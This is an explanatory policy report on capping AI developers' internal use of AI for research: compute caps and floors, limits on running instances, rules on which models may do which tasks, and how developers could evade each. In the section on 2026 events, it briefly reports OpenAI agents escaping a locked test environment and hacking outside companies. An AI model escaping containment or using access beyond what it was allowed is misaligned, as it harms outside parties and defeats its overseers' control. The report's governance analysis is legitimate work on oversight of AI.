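# Capping the computing power AI developers use for internal AI research, as an alternative to stopping internal use

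## What AI developers run internally, and what a partial limit would restrict

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their competitors use their own AI models, often before the public has access to them, to write code, run experiments and help prepare the next model. Many people in the field, including staff at these companies, worry that this could speed up AI development beyond what humans can supervise. One response would be to forbid internal use. A milder one is a partial limit, which restricts internal AI use for research without ending it. Such a limit might cap the computing power used for research, cap the number of model copies running at once, or specify which models may do which tasks.

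### Training, experiments and inference

AI developers own or rent large numbers of specialised chips. The computing power these chips provide, called compute, has four main uses. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside a model until the model performs well, which can take months for a leading model. Experiments are smaller runs that test an idea before researchers commit a large training run to it. External inference means running a trained model to produce output for outside customers. Internal inference means running a trained model for the developer's own purposes, and it includes AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to work through tasks with many steps. Research compute here means all computing power used to improve AI: experiments, training, and the internal inference that supports them.

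*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Models can already help with parts of all four, though unevenly. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop of company researchers, officials and academics, where engineering, especially coding, stood out as the area where AI was most useful.

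Training and inference overlap more than these definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, but it happens inside a training run, so a developer could count the computing power used for the attempts as either training or inference.

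Other research work has the same ambiguity. Toner and colleagues report that developers use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems, and that one company employee at their workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. An inspector who saw only that a chip was running a finished model could not tell whether it was answering a customer, fixing a bug or producing training material for a future model. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could shift compute towards internal inference, and they recommend that companies track how compute is split between uses. They consider this one of the more straightforward things to measure, but note that someone still has to develop systems to classify compute by use.

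### The feedback loop

All the proposed limits respond to the worry that models will do research that produces better models, which will then do more and better research. AI systems could eventually design and build their own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Such a loop might not need ever more chips, which factories can only supply slowly, because better training methods, data and model designs all raise what existing chips can do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress accelerates on constant hardware because AI systems keep improving AI software.

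Each software improvement lets the same chips do more research, but later improvements take more effort because the easy ones are found first. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the pace of research. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Forethought judges from the historical record that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles roughly every six months, though results vary widely across the studies behind that figure.

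A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments in parallel, and each new generation of models may need months of training. Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent an intelligence explosion, since more efficient algorithms also make experiments and training runs require less compute. A compute cap would deliberately worsen the first obstacle by further limiting how many experiments developers could run at once.

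Experts disagree about whether any of this will happen. The participants with strong views at the July 2025 workshop fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to highly automated research and the other expecting a slower rise and an early plateau. They broadly agreed that explosive scenarios are possible and that preparation should start now. Toner and colleagues note that the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the dispute. They also distinguish two harms. Automation leaves humans with less understanding of the research and less control over it, and faster progress leaves everyone else less time to react. A partial limit could address the second harm without doing much about the first.

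### How much developers use their own models

Almost everything the public knows about internal use comes from what companies choose to release. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026 the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.

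All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic itself discounts two of them. It says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, and it expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, the gain from coding agents alone is more than twofold in all the standard economic models he used. This is his own opinion, and colleagues at METR disagree.

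One project shows this work at its most independent. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the stronger model's performance with a weak supervisor and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

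AI models remain weaker at judging what to work on. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour. A Claude judge, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

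METR carried out the best outside check so far, examining Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff had access to internal benchmark scores, training data and compute figures, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the main findings. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that this share is very uncertain.

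METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, so a regulator who watched only that growth would have missed the speed-up. The models Anthropic used internally were also not the ones it was selling. It had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A rule that took effect only when a model went on sale would not have covered them.

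In informal polls reported in the same investigation, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. According to Infobae, METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor. Anthropic says one reason is that human code review became the new bottleneck as more code moved through the company. METR also heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

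Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. Developers will raise the same objection with anyone who has to verify a limit.

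### Three partial limits and a full stop

A compute cap is a ceiling on research compute, set as an absolute amount, a rate or a share of the total. For example, if a developer spent 40% of its compute on serving customers and 60% on research, a cap might hold its research to 50%. A regulator could write the same rule as an external-inference floor, which would require at least half of all compute to serve outside customers. Either way, the developer would have to move 10% of its total compute out of research, but it could choose whether to cut experiments, training or agents.

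A limit on instances would cap how many copies of a model can run at once, perhaps at 10,000, with each copy working on its own tasks. This would restrict how much work can be done in parallel. The 800 agent-hours in Anthropic's safety project would take ten instances a little over three days, if the work divided evenly, and a single instance more than a month. Chips left idle by the limit could still be used for training unless another rule prevented it.

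The remaining partial limit restricts which models may do which tasks. For example, a waiting period could bar a newly trained model from helping to make later models more capable during, say, its first 14 days. The developer could still run older models on as many chips as it liked. Companies may already have a starting point for such rules, since Chan and colleagues propose that they keep lists of the actions an AI system may take with and without human approval.

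A full stop bars a developer from using any model internally, or any model above a given capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would allow both full stops and partial limits. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that regulators could block the internal deployment of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. That would be a full stop for that model. The law would separately limit recursive self-improvement, according to the same article. A general stop would also end uses that few people object to. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged, and the company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public chatbot site.

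### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026, AI companies' own staff took up the idea of slowing automated research, which had previously come from outside critics. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and later said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

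A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 by the next day. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

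The signers asked for the means to slow down later, not for a stop or a pause. By contrast, a 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, sought a moratorium on superintelligence and drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Fortune (2026) found the wording of the July letter careful and slightly vague, and the vagueness helped it gather signatures. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that people could sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the signers' differing views. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather have the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily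 before the government steps in. The letter is therefore good evidence that insiders want tools for slowing down, but not that they favor any particular one.

The case for partial limits depends partly on whether they are easier to enforce and verify than a full stop. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A partial limit would restrict each company less, which may make agreement easier and cheating less tempting. But an inspector would have to separate permitted use from forbidden use and then measure the amount, whereas a single forbidden use is enough to show that a company has broken a total ban.

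Partial limits may not slow progress enough to matter, because a developer under a cap will drop its least useful research first, and every gain in software efficiency will let it do more with its remaining compute.

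## Defining a compute cap: what counts and in what unit

A compute cap could cover all research compute or only the chips that run research agents. Capping only the agents' chips would target the part of research that could close the feedback loop, but it would be easy to get around.

Suppose a developer with 1,000,000 chips uses 400,000 to serve customers, 150,000 to run research agents and 450,000 for experiments and training. If a regulator limited agents to 50,000 chips, the developer could move the other 100,000 to experiments and training, and its research compute would stay at 600,000 chips. The developer would lose something, since it presumably chose the split that worked best. But Forethought counts the scarcity of chips for experiments among the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion, and a cap on agents would ease that scarcity. The developer could also use the extra chips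 to train a better model, which would make each remaining agent more useful.

A cap on individual training runs would leave even more research uncovered. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs that produce released models took up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, basic research, models the companies never released, and synthetic data (training material generated by a model). The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but final runs were a minority of spending at all three. A cap meant to limit research as a whole has to cover experiments, training and internal inference together.

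### How developers divide their compute

The split in the example is fairly realistic, as far as outsiders can tell. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, which puts research at roughly 74%. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI spread some of the costs over. They probably also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products, and including that would raise the share that serves customers. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that research compute cost $4.1 billion and inference $2.7 billion, which puts research at about 60%.

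Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, gives more recent figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at most another 7% to free use of Claude. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use, up from about half in the first half of 2025. Some of these figures are the article's own estimates.

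None of this separates research agents from other internal use. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split, so the 15% for agents in the example is a guess. To cap agents alone, a regulator would need a figure that none of these companies has published, whereas their accounts already give a rough figure for total research compute.

### Three proposed designs

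In June 2026 the Substack writer felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposed a hard cap on the compute each company may use for research in a year. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax on research compute at a rate that rises with use, starting above a threshold to spare small companies. A separate cap on the size of any single training run would act as a backstop. Companies could earn a higher research cap with an approved safety case, a structured argument that they can manage the risks of faster progress.

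felipecalerof argues that a cap suits harms that arrive suddenly, such as losing control of a model, because it directly limits how much compute developers use. A tax suits harms that grow gradually, such as changes that society needs time to adapt to, because it discourages the least valuable research and lets the rest continue. But with a tax, the regulator is less certain how much compute will be used, since a company that expects large enough profits will pay it. The proposal doesn't specify the level of the cap or the tax rate.

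A yearly allowance also lets the developer choose when to use it. If the allowance equalled 300,000 chips running all year, the developer in the example could run all 600,000 of its research chips for six months and then stop. The regulator may have wanted to prevent six months of research at full speed. The cap on single training runs helps somewhat, since it stops a company from using its whole allowance on one run, but a monthly allowance or a limit on the rate of compute use would solve the problem more directly.

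AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of AI forecasters published a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, sets minimums for other uses instead of a maximum for research. At least 70% of a leading developer's compute would have to serve outside customers. At least 25% would have to go to safety research whose results the developer publishes, or to outside safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, meaning work that makes models more capable. For the developer in the example, the floors would have this effect:

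| Use | Chips before | Chips under the floors |
|---|---|---|
| External inference | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | 0 | 250,000 |
| Capability research | 600,000 | 50,000 |

The table counts all 600,000 research chips as used for capability research, though a real developer would already use some of them for safety work. The number of chips used for capability research falls by about 92%. If the developer split the remaining chips in the same proportions as before, 12,500 would run agents and 37,500 would run experiments and training. The true cut would be smaller, because some published safety research also helps make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modeling that this spillover is worth another 5% of compute.

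The cut would also be smaller at first, because the group suggests starting the safety floor at around 5% and raising it only once the publication rules work well. If the external-inference floor were 70% during that phase, the developer could still use 250,000 chips for capability research.

Whether the developer could meet the 70% floor depends on customer demand. If customers wanted no more than the 400,000 chips they use now, the developer could run only about 571,000 chips in total. It would have to leave about 429,000 idle, and its capability research would fall to about 29,000 chips. The rule would need to specify that the percentages apply to compute in use, because a developer with too few customers could never have them using 70% of the compute it owns or rents.

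Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so customers might use many of the chips that a floor would free. But Anthropic would have to roughly double the share of its compute that serves customers, from at most 34% to 70%, and nobody knows whether there would be enough demand without large price cuts. Smaller developers would struggle more. Epoch AI's figures imply that inference made up about 21% of compute spending at MiniMax and 5% at Z.ai, and a start-up with no product yet could not do any research under a floor. The AI Futures Project limits its proposal to frontier companies, which avoids most of this problem but requires the regulator to decide which companies qualify.

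In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre instead aimed to prevent AI far beyond human ability. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes limiting how fast an AI system may run, starting at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, and limiting the total compute behind a model to 10²⁷ operations. By his rough conversion, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 100 of its newer B200 chips perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second. The speed limit therefore corresponds to about 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s.

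This limit applies to each AI system, and a company can run many systems. If the 150,000 agent chips in the example were H100s, they would exceed the limit as one system but comply if split into two unconnected groups of 75,000. If they were B200s, the developer would have to split them into at least 15 groups.

Whether the groups count as unconnected depends on Aguirre's accounting rules. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* adds up every computation that could have changed an output, tracing back until it reaches an input that a human has significantly changed. Agents that built on one another's code would count as one system, unless a human engineer had substantially reworked the code in between. This makes sense as a barrier against a single runaway system, but it would do little to limit a company's total research.

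### Publishing safety research instead of judging it

If safety research has its own allowance, developers have a reason to call their work safety research. They would often be partly right. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most research mixes the two and developers know far more about their own work than regulators do.

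Its solution is to have auditors check whether the developer has published the work, without asking what the work was for. A company that used its safety allowance for capability research would have to share the results with its competitors, which removes most of the incentive to misuse the allowance. Publication would also let outsiders notice obvious cheating.

The AI Futures Project argues that such a company would pay for all the compute but share the benefits. This argument is weaker under a compulsory floor, because the company has to use the 25% anyway and publishing a capability result takes no extra chips. The company might prefer a result that improves everyone's products, including its own, to a safety finding that improves none. Publication could then turn one company's private advance into progress for the whole industry, including developers in countries without a cap. The AI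 Futures Project itself would not want the United States to publish all its AI research unless other countries did the same, partly because Chinese companies would benefit.

Requiring publication also makes safety research less useful. If developers had to publish all their code and outputs, they would keep their latest methods and production code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking them. Researchers would then study older or simpler systems than the ones that pose the most risk. The AI Futures Project proposes a compromise in which developers publish all results by default but may withhold some code under exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that developers still published any progress on capabilities.

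The compromise brings back some of the judgement that the rule was supposed to avoid, since auditors have to recognise progress on capabilities before they can insist on its publication. But they would make that judgement only for the requests, not for every job on 250,000 chips. The group thinks one alternative is competitive with its own proposal. Developers would keep their safety research private, and auditors would confirm its purpose and estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in its leading models. The regulator would then adjust the floor according to that gain. This would let researchers study the newest systems, but it relies entirely on auditors being able to tell safety research from capabilities research.

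### Operations, chip-hours, tokens or money

A cap also needs a unit. felipecalerof would count operations across all of a company's research, including failed runs, arguing that spending and chip-hours are easier to manipulate and that they affect companies unevenly.

Operations come closest to measuring the work chips do, but the same number of operations can take different amounts of chip time. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so developers get only a fraction of the operations the hardware could perform. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training achieves between 15% and 35% of the maximum. A training run of 10²⁷ operations on 50,000 chips similar to the H100 would take about 22 months at 35% and more than four years at 15%.

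Inference generally uses chips less fully than training does, so a cap on operations would favor automated research by AI agents, the activity that most worries the cap's supporters. If training ran at 30% of a chip's maximum speed and agents ran at 10%, a developer that shifted its allowance from training to agents could keep three times as many chips busy.

A cap on operations also has to specify how to count operations at each level of numerical precision, or developers could change their reported totals by changing number formats. Chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. Denain and Wu credit the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with about 50% more operations per second when a developer trains in a low-precision format. Lower precision probably also explains part of the tenfold gap between the H100 and the B200 in Aguirre's conversion.

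Chip-hours are simpler, because an inspector can count chips and the hours they run without knowing what the chips calculate. But a plain count treats old and new chips as equal. Suppose 300,000 of the developer's chips were B200s and 700,000 were H100s, and the rule required 70% of chips to serve customers. The developer could serve customers on the H100s and keep every B200 for research. On Aguirre's conversion, research would have 81% of the developer's computing power. A regulator can reduce this problem by counting each chip as a multiple of one model, but the multiple again depends on the number format.

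Tokens are the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token. Billing records therefore already measure much of external inference in tokens. A token limit would be a natural way to cap agents, but it would miss most experiments and training. It would also count a token from a small model the same as one from a very large model, though the large model uses far more compute and probably does better research. Developers would therefore run their largest models for everything.

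Money is the unit outsiders can see most easily, and all the real splits above are in dollars. However, the same budget can buy very different amounts of compute. Denain and Wu use prices from $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and Anthropic says the short-term capacity it buys when demand exceeds supply typically costs more per unit. A dollar limit would also allow more compute as chips improved. Company accounts may not list compute separately. For example, The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, a category that normally includes salaries as well as chips.

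Operations are the best unit for the legal limit, as long as the rule specifies the number format. Chip-hours, adjusted for the type of chip, are better for everyday inspection, and spending can serve as a rough check on both.

The regulator also has to choose between capping a fixed amount of computing power and capping a share of each developer's total. A cap set as a share rises as the company grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. If the developer in the example grew that fast, its 5% for capability research would rise from 50,000 chips to 150,000 after one year and 450,000 after two. During the third year it would pass the 600,000 chips it had before the floors took effect. A fixed amount would not grow, but it would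 bind only the largest companies. felipecalerof notes that smaller rivals could then catch up, which would make some risks worse because more companies would have dangerous models.

### Uses that are hard to classify

felipecalerof suggests counting any computing that the company controls, or buys from another company's AI service, if the output benefits research "in some way". The AI Futures floors work in reverse, since everything counts against the last 5% unless it serves outside customers or the developer publishes it as safety research. Office work shows the difference. A finance team that uses the company's model to prepare accounts does not benefit research, so felipecalerof's test would leave it out, while the floors would include it. Including it seems better, because an exemption for office work would give developers an easy label for hidden research, and ordinary office use is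 probably small next to the compute that research agents need.

Reinforcement learning is easier to classify under a cap on all research compute than under a cap on agents, because training and internal inference both count toward the broader cap. The developer therefore gains nothing by relabeling one as the other.

Work for customers is difficult to classify because the same chips could serve a customer and produce training material. When a customer asks Claude to fix a program, for example, Anthropic could in principle save the session and train a later model on it. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers from training on customer data or any other data they keep from external inference. This rule is stricter than splitting the chips between customer work and research, but an auditor could apply it without estimating how much each session helped research.

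The compute used to generate synthetic data should count when the developer generates it. Aguirre's rules also count the training of any larger model that produced the data, which would catch a company that trained a huge model, used it to teach a small one and reported only the small one's training. A developer could also pay another company to generate the data or to run practice tasks and return the best attempts, so the AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data. A developer that expected a cap could generate large amounts of data beforehand and train on it later. Aguirre's limit on the total compute behind a model would still count the compute used to generate that data. A yearly cap on research compute and the AI Futures floors would miss it, because they cover only what a developer does while they are in force. A regulator that announced such a cap long in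 advance would give developers time to stockpile data.

felipecalerof and Aguirre disagree about failed work. Aguirre leaves out trial models that humans decide to discard, because he wants to measure what went into the finished model. felipecalerof includes failed runs. For a cap on research, felipecalerof is right. Most experiments never become part of a product, yet they show developers what works, and leaving them out would exempt much of the research that the cap is supposed to limit.

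Evaluations test what a model can do and whether it behaves safely. They also help developers decide how to train the next model, so they would count as research under felipecalerof's test. A developer short of compute would then be tempted to test less. One solution would be a small separate allowance for tests that a regulator requires, fixed in size so that developers could not use it to hide other work.

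Monitoring creates a similar problem. Some developers use AI models to watch for misuse by customers, and this should count as external inference because it is part of serving them. Monitoring internal research agents is harder to classify. If it counted as capability research, it would use compute that could otherwise run agents, so a developer under a tight cap would want to monitor as little as possible. If it counted as safety research, the AI Futures floors would require the developer to publish the results by default, and records of what research agents do would reveal the research. The most practical rule may be to let auditors see these records in full while the developer publishes only summaries.

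A cap must also cover rented chips, because AI developers rent most of the chips they use. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's cloud spending as all of its compute for 2024, since the company owned very few AI chips that year. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion in agreements for Anthropic to use chips through Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and other suppliers. A cap on only the chips developers own would exclude almost all of this computing power. The cap should apply to the company that decides what the chips do, and suppliers' records could help confirm the total.

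A less obvious gap is renting finished models. If two developers each used the other's model for research, each would count its rival's agents as outside customers, and both could report that they were serving customers while their research continued. felipecalerof's test closes this gap because it counts what a company spends on other companies' models. The AI Futures ban on buying AI-generated data might not close it, because although the ban clearly covers training material, a developer could argue that code from a rival's model is an ordinary purchase.

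felipecalerof warns that a cap on each company would also encourage companies to split up, since two companies would have two allowances, and says that regulators would need to count related companies together. A percentage floor is harder to evade this way, because a separate research company with no customers could not meet it. But the parent company could sell inference to its former research division and report it as external. A rule that treated companies under common control as one, and did not count inference sold between them as external, would address both tactics.

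## Limiting the number of AI instances running at once

Anthropic has published a count of its agents that could serve as a starting point for a limit on instances. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. A regulator might order Anthropic to run no more than 10,000 at once. To comply, Anthropic would need to know what counts as one agent, which is not clear from how developers run models.

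### How one model serves many agents

A developer can run 30,000 agents on far fewer than 30,000 copies of a model, because each copy serves many agents. A leading model is too large for a single chip, so the developer spreads each copy's weights across a group of chips. To produce a token, the chips must read the weights from memory, and producing one token each for fifty agents takes little longer than producing one for a single agent. The serving software therefore gathers requests into a batch and produces one token for every request on each pass. The agents in a batch share the weights, and only the context is separate for each agent. An agent's context consists of its instructions, the text it has read and written so far, and the results of any tools it has used.

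A developer can make each agent faster by running fewer of them in a batch. Suppose a group of chips takes 20 milliseconds per pass with 50 requests in the batch. Each agent then gets 50 tokens per second, and the group produces 2,500. With only 5 requests, a pass might take 10 milliseconds, so each agent would run twice as fast, but the group would produce only 500 tokens per second. Developers normally avoid wasting this much capacity, but a developer under a tight limit on instances would have spare chips and could accept the loss.

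It is also unclear where one agent ends and another begins. An agent can start sub-agents, each with its own context, and combine their results. This is common enough that Anthropic lists directing other agents or automated pipelines as one of nine kinds of work people do with Claude Code, its coding agent. An agent can also split halfway through a task to try two solutions from the same starting point. Agents also pause, and a regulator would have to decide whether one waiting for an answer still counts. Anthropic found that in the longest Claude Code sessions the agent worked for more than 45 minutes before stopping, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Researchers have several competing definitions of an agent, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) does not choose among them.

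### Three ways to count

The regulator could count open sessions. A session would begin when an agent receives a task and its own context, and end when the developer closes it. A session is closest to what most people mean by an agent, but developers could easily get around a limit on sessions. Research agents often wait for code or experiments to finish. A developer could save each waiting agent's context, close the session and reopen it when the results arrive. If agents waited two-thirds of the time, the developer could keep 30,000 of them at work with about 10,000 sessions open. It could also run sub-agents inside a session and report only the session.

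The rule could close both gaps by counting every context that has produced a token in the past 24 hours, including sub-agents' contexts. But an agent that ran 20 sub-agents for one minute each would then count as 21 instances for a whole day, so developers would give more tasks to fewer, longer-lived agents.

Another option is to count concurrent requests, meaning those for which the chips are producing tokens at a given moment. The serving software already has to track these, so the developer would have a log. However, agents make no requests while they wait. If 30,000 agents waited two-thirds of the time, they would already average 10,000 concurrent requests, and could comply with a limit of 10,000 if a queue kept the peaks under the limit. A developer could also fit more work under the limit by serving each request faster or putting two tasks into one request.

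A limit on tokens per second would instead cap the total output of all the agents. Closing sessions, hiding sub-agents and serving the model faster would no longer help a developer get around the limit. The table compares the three measures for agents that write 50 tokens per second at normal speed. In the last row, the lead agents wait while their sub-agents work.

| How the developer runs its agents | Open sessions | Concurrent requests | Tokens per second |
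|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 agents, always writing | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 30,000 agents, waiting two-thirds of the time | 30,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 3,000 agents at ten times the speed, always writing | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 3,000 lead agents with ten unreported sub-agents each | 3,000 | 30,000 | 1,500,000 |

Under a limit on total tokens, a developer could get more research from each token by using its largest model for everything, as it could under the token-based compute cap described earlier. It could also have agents write ordinary programs that do more of the work without a model. The limit also would not keep groups of agents small, because it does not restrict the number of agents.

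### When a count needs a speed limit

Thirty thousand agents running all week work about 5 million hours, as many as 126,000 people working forty-hour weeks, but they are not equal to that many employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on Epoch's own work tasks, in which none met Epoch's standard for employees.

Agent-hours are also a poor measure of work when speed can change. If the developer replaced its 30,000 agents with 3,000 running ten times as fast, its reported agent-hours would fall by 90%, to about 500,000 a week, but the agents would produce as many tokens as before. A tenfold increase in speed would probably require special chips as well as small batches. But a developer that had to cut from 30,000 agents to 10,000 would need only a threefold increase to produce the same number of tokens.

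A limit on the number of AI instances doesn't account for how fast each one works. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee, each with the same skills and thinking 30 times as fast as a human. That would multiply the company's labour by 900. A company with 1,000 employees would have 30,000 agents, the same number that Anthropic's platform ran in August, and they would do as much work as 900,000 people without exceeding a limit of 30,000 instances.

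A cap on the number of instances therefore needs a speed limit as well if the regulator wants to limit how much work agents do or how quickly research moves. The cap is enough by itself only if the aim is to keep the number of agents small for its own sake, or if the developer has no practical way to run them faster. The simplest speed limit is a maximum number of tokens per second for each instance. If 10,000 instances could each generate at most 50 tokens per second, their total output could not exceed 500,000 tokens per second.

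A limit on total tokens would allow the same output, but the developer could produce it with 1,000 agents running ten times as fast. This would speed up research that consists of a long chain of steps, because each step would finish sooner. A speed limit on each context would prevent this. Splitting the chain among several agents would not get around the limit, because each agent would have to wait for the one before it.

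### What extra copies add to research

Extra copies of a model add less and less to research because some steps have to follow one another. The economist Trammell (2026) compares research with production in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce little more than one would. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

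Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because people have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research has similar delays. A training run includes calculations that must be done in sequence, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them. Agents also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and spread out across promising directions.

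AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical weights and contexts, and share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers a project can use. But copies of one model also share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Tests of individual agents show a more modest benefit from parallel work. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, splitting a token budget among several parallel attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds, while using it all on one long attempt gives the agent room for extended work.

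The size of the ceiling affects the feedback loop between better AI models and faster research. If methods for coordinating agents improve at least as quickly as the AI workforce grows, Trammell's model gives the same result as models that ignore coordination problems. If they improve more slowly, an intelligence explosion could still happen but would take longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

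Forethought's interviews also suggest diminishing returns. The five researchers interviewed thought that 900 times as much labour might make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, though they were highly uncertain. Most saw the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting for compute. They expected the biggest gains in small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time, but some techniques work only at large scale. Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

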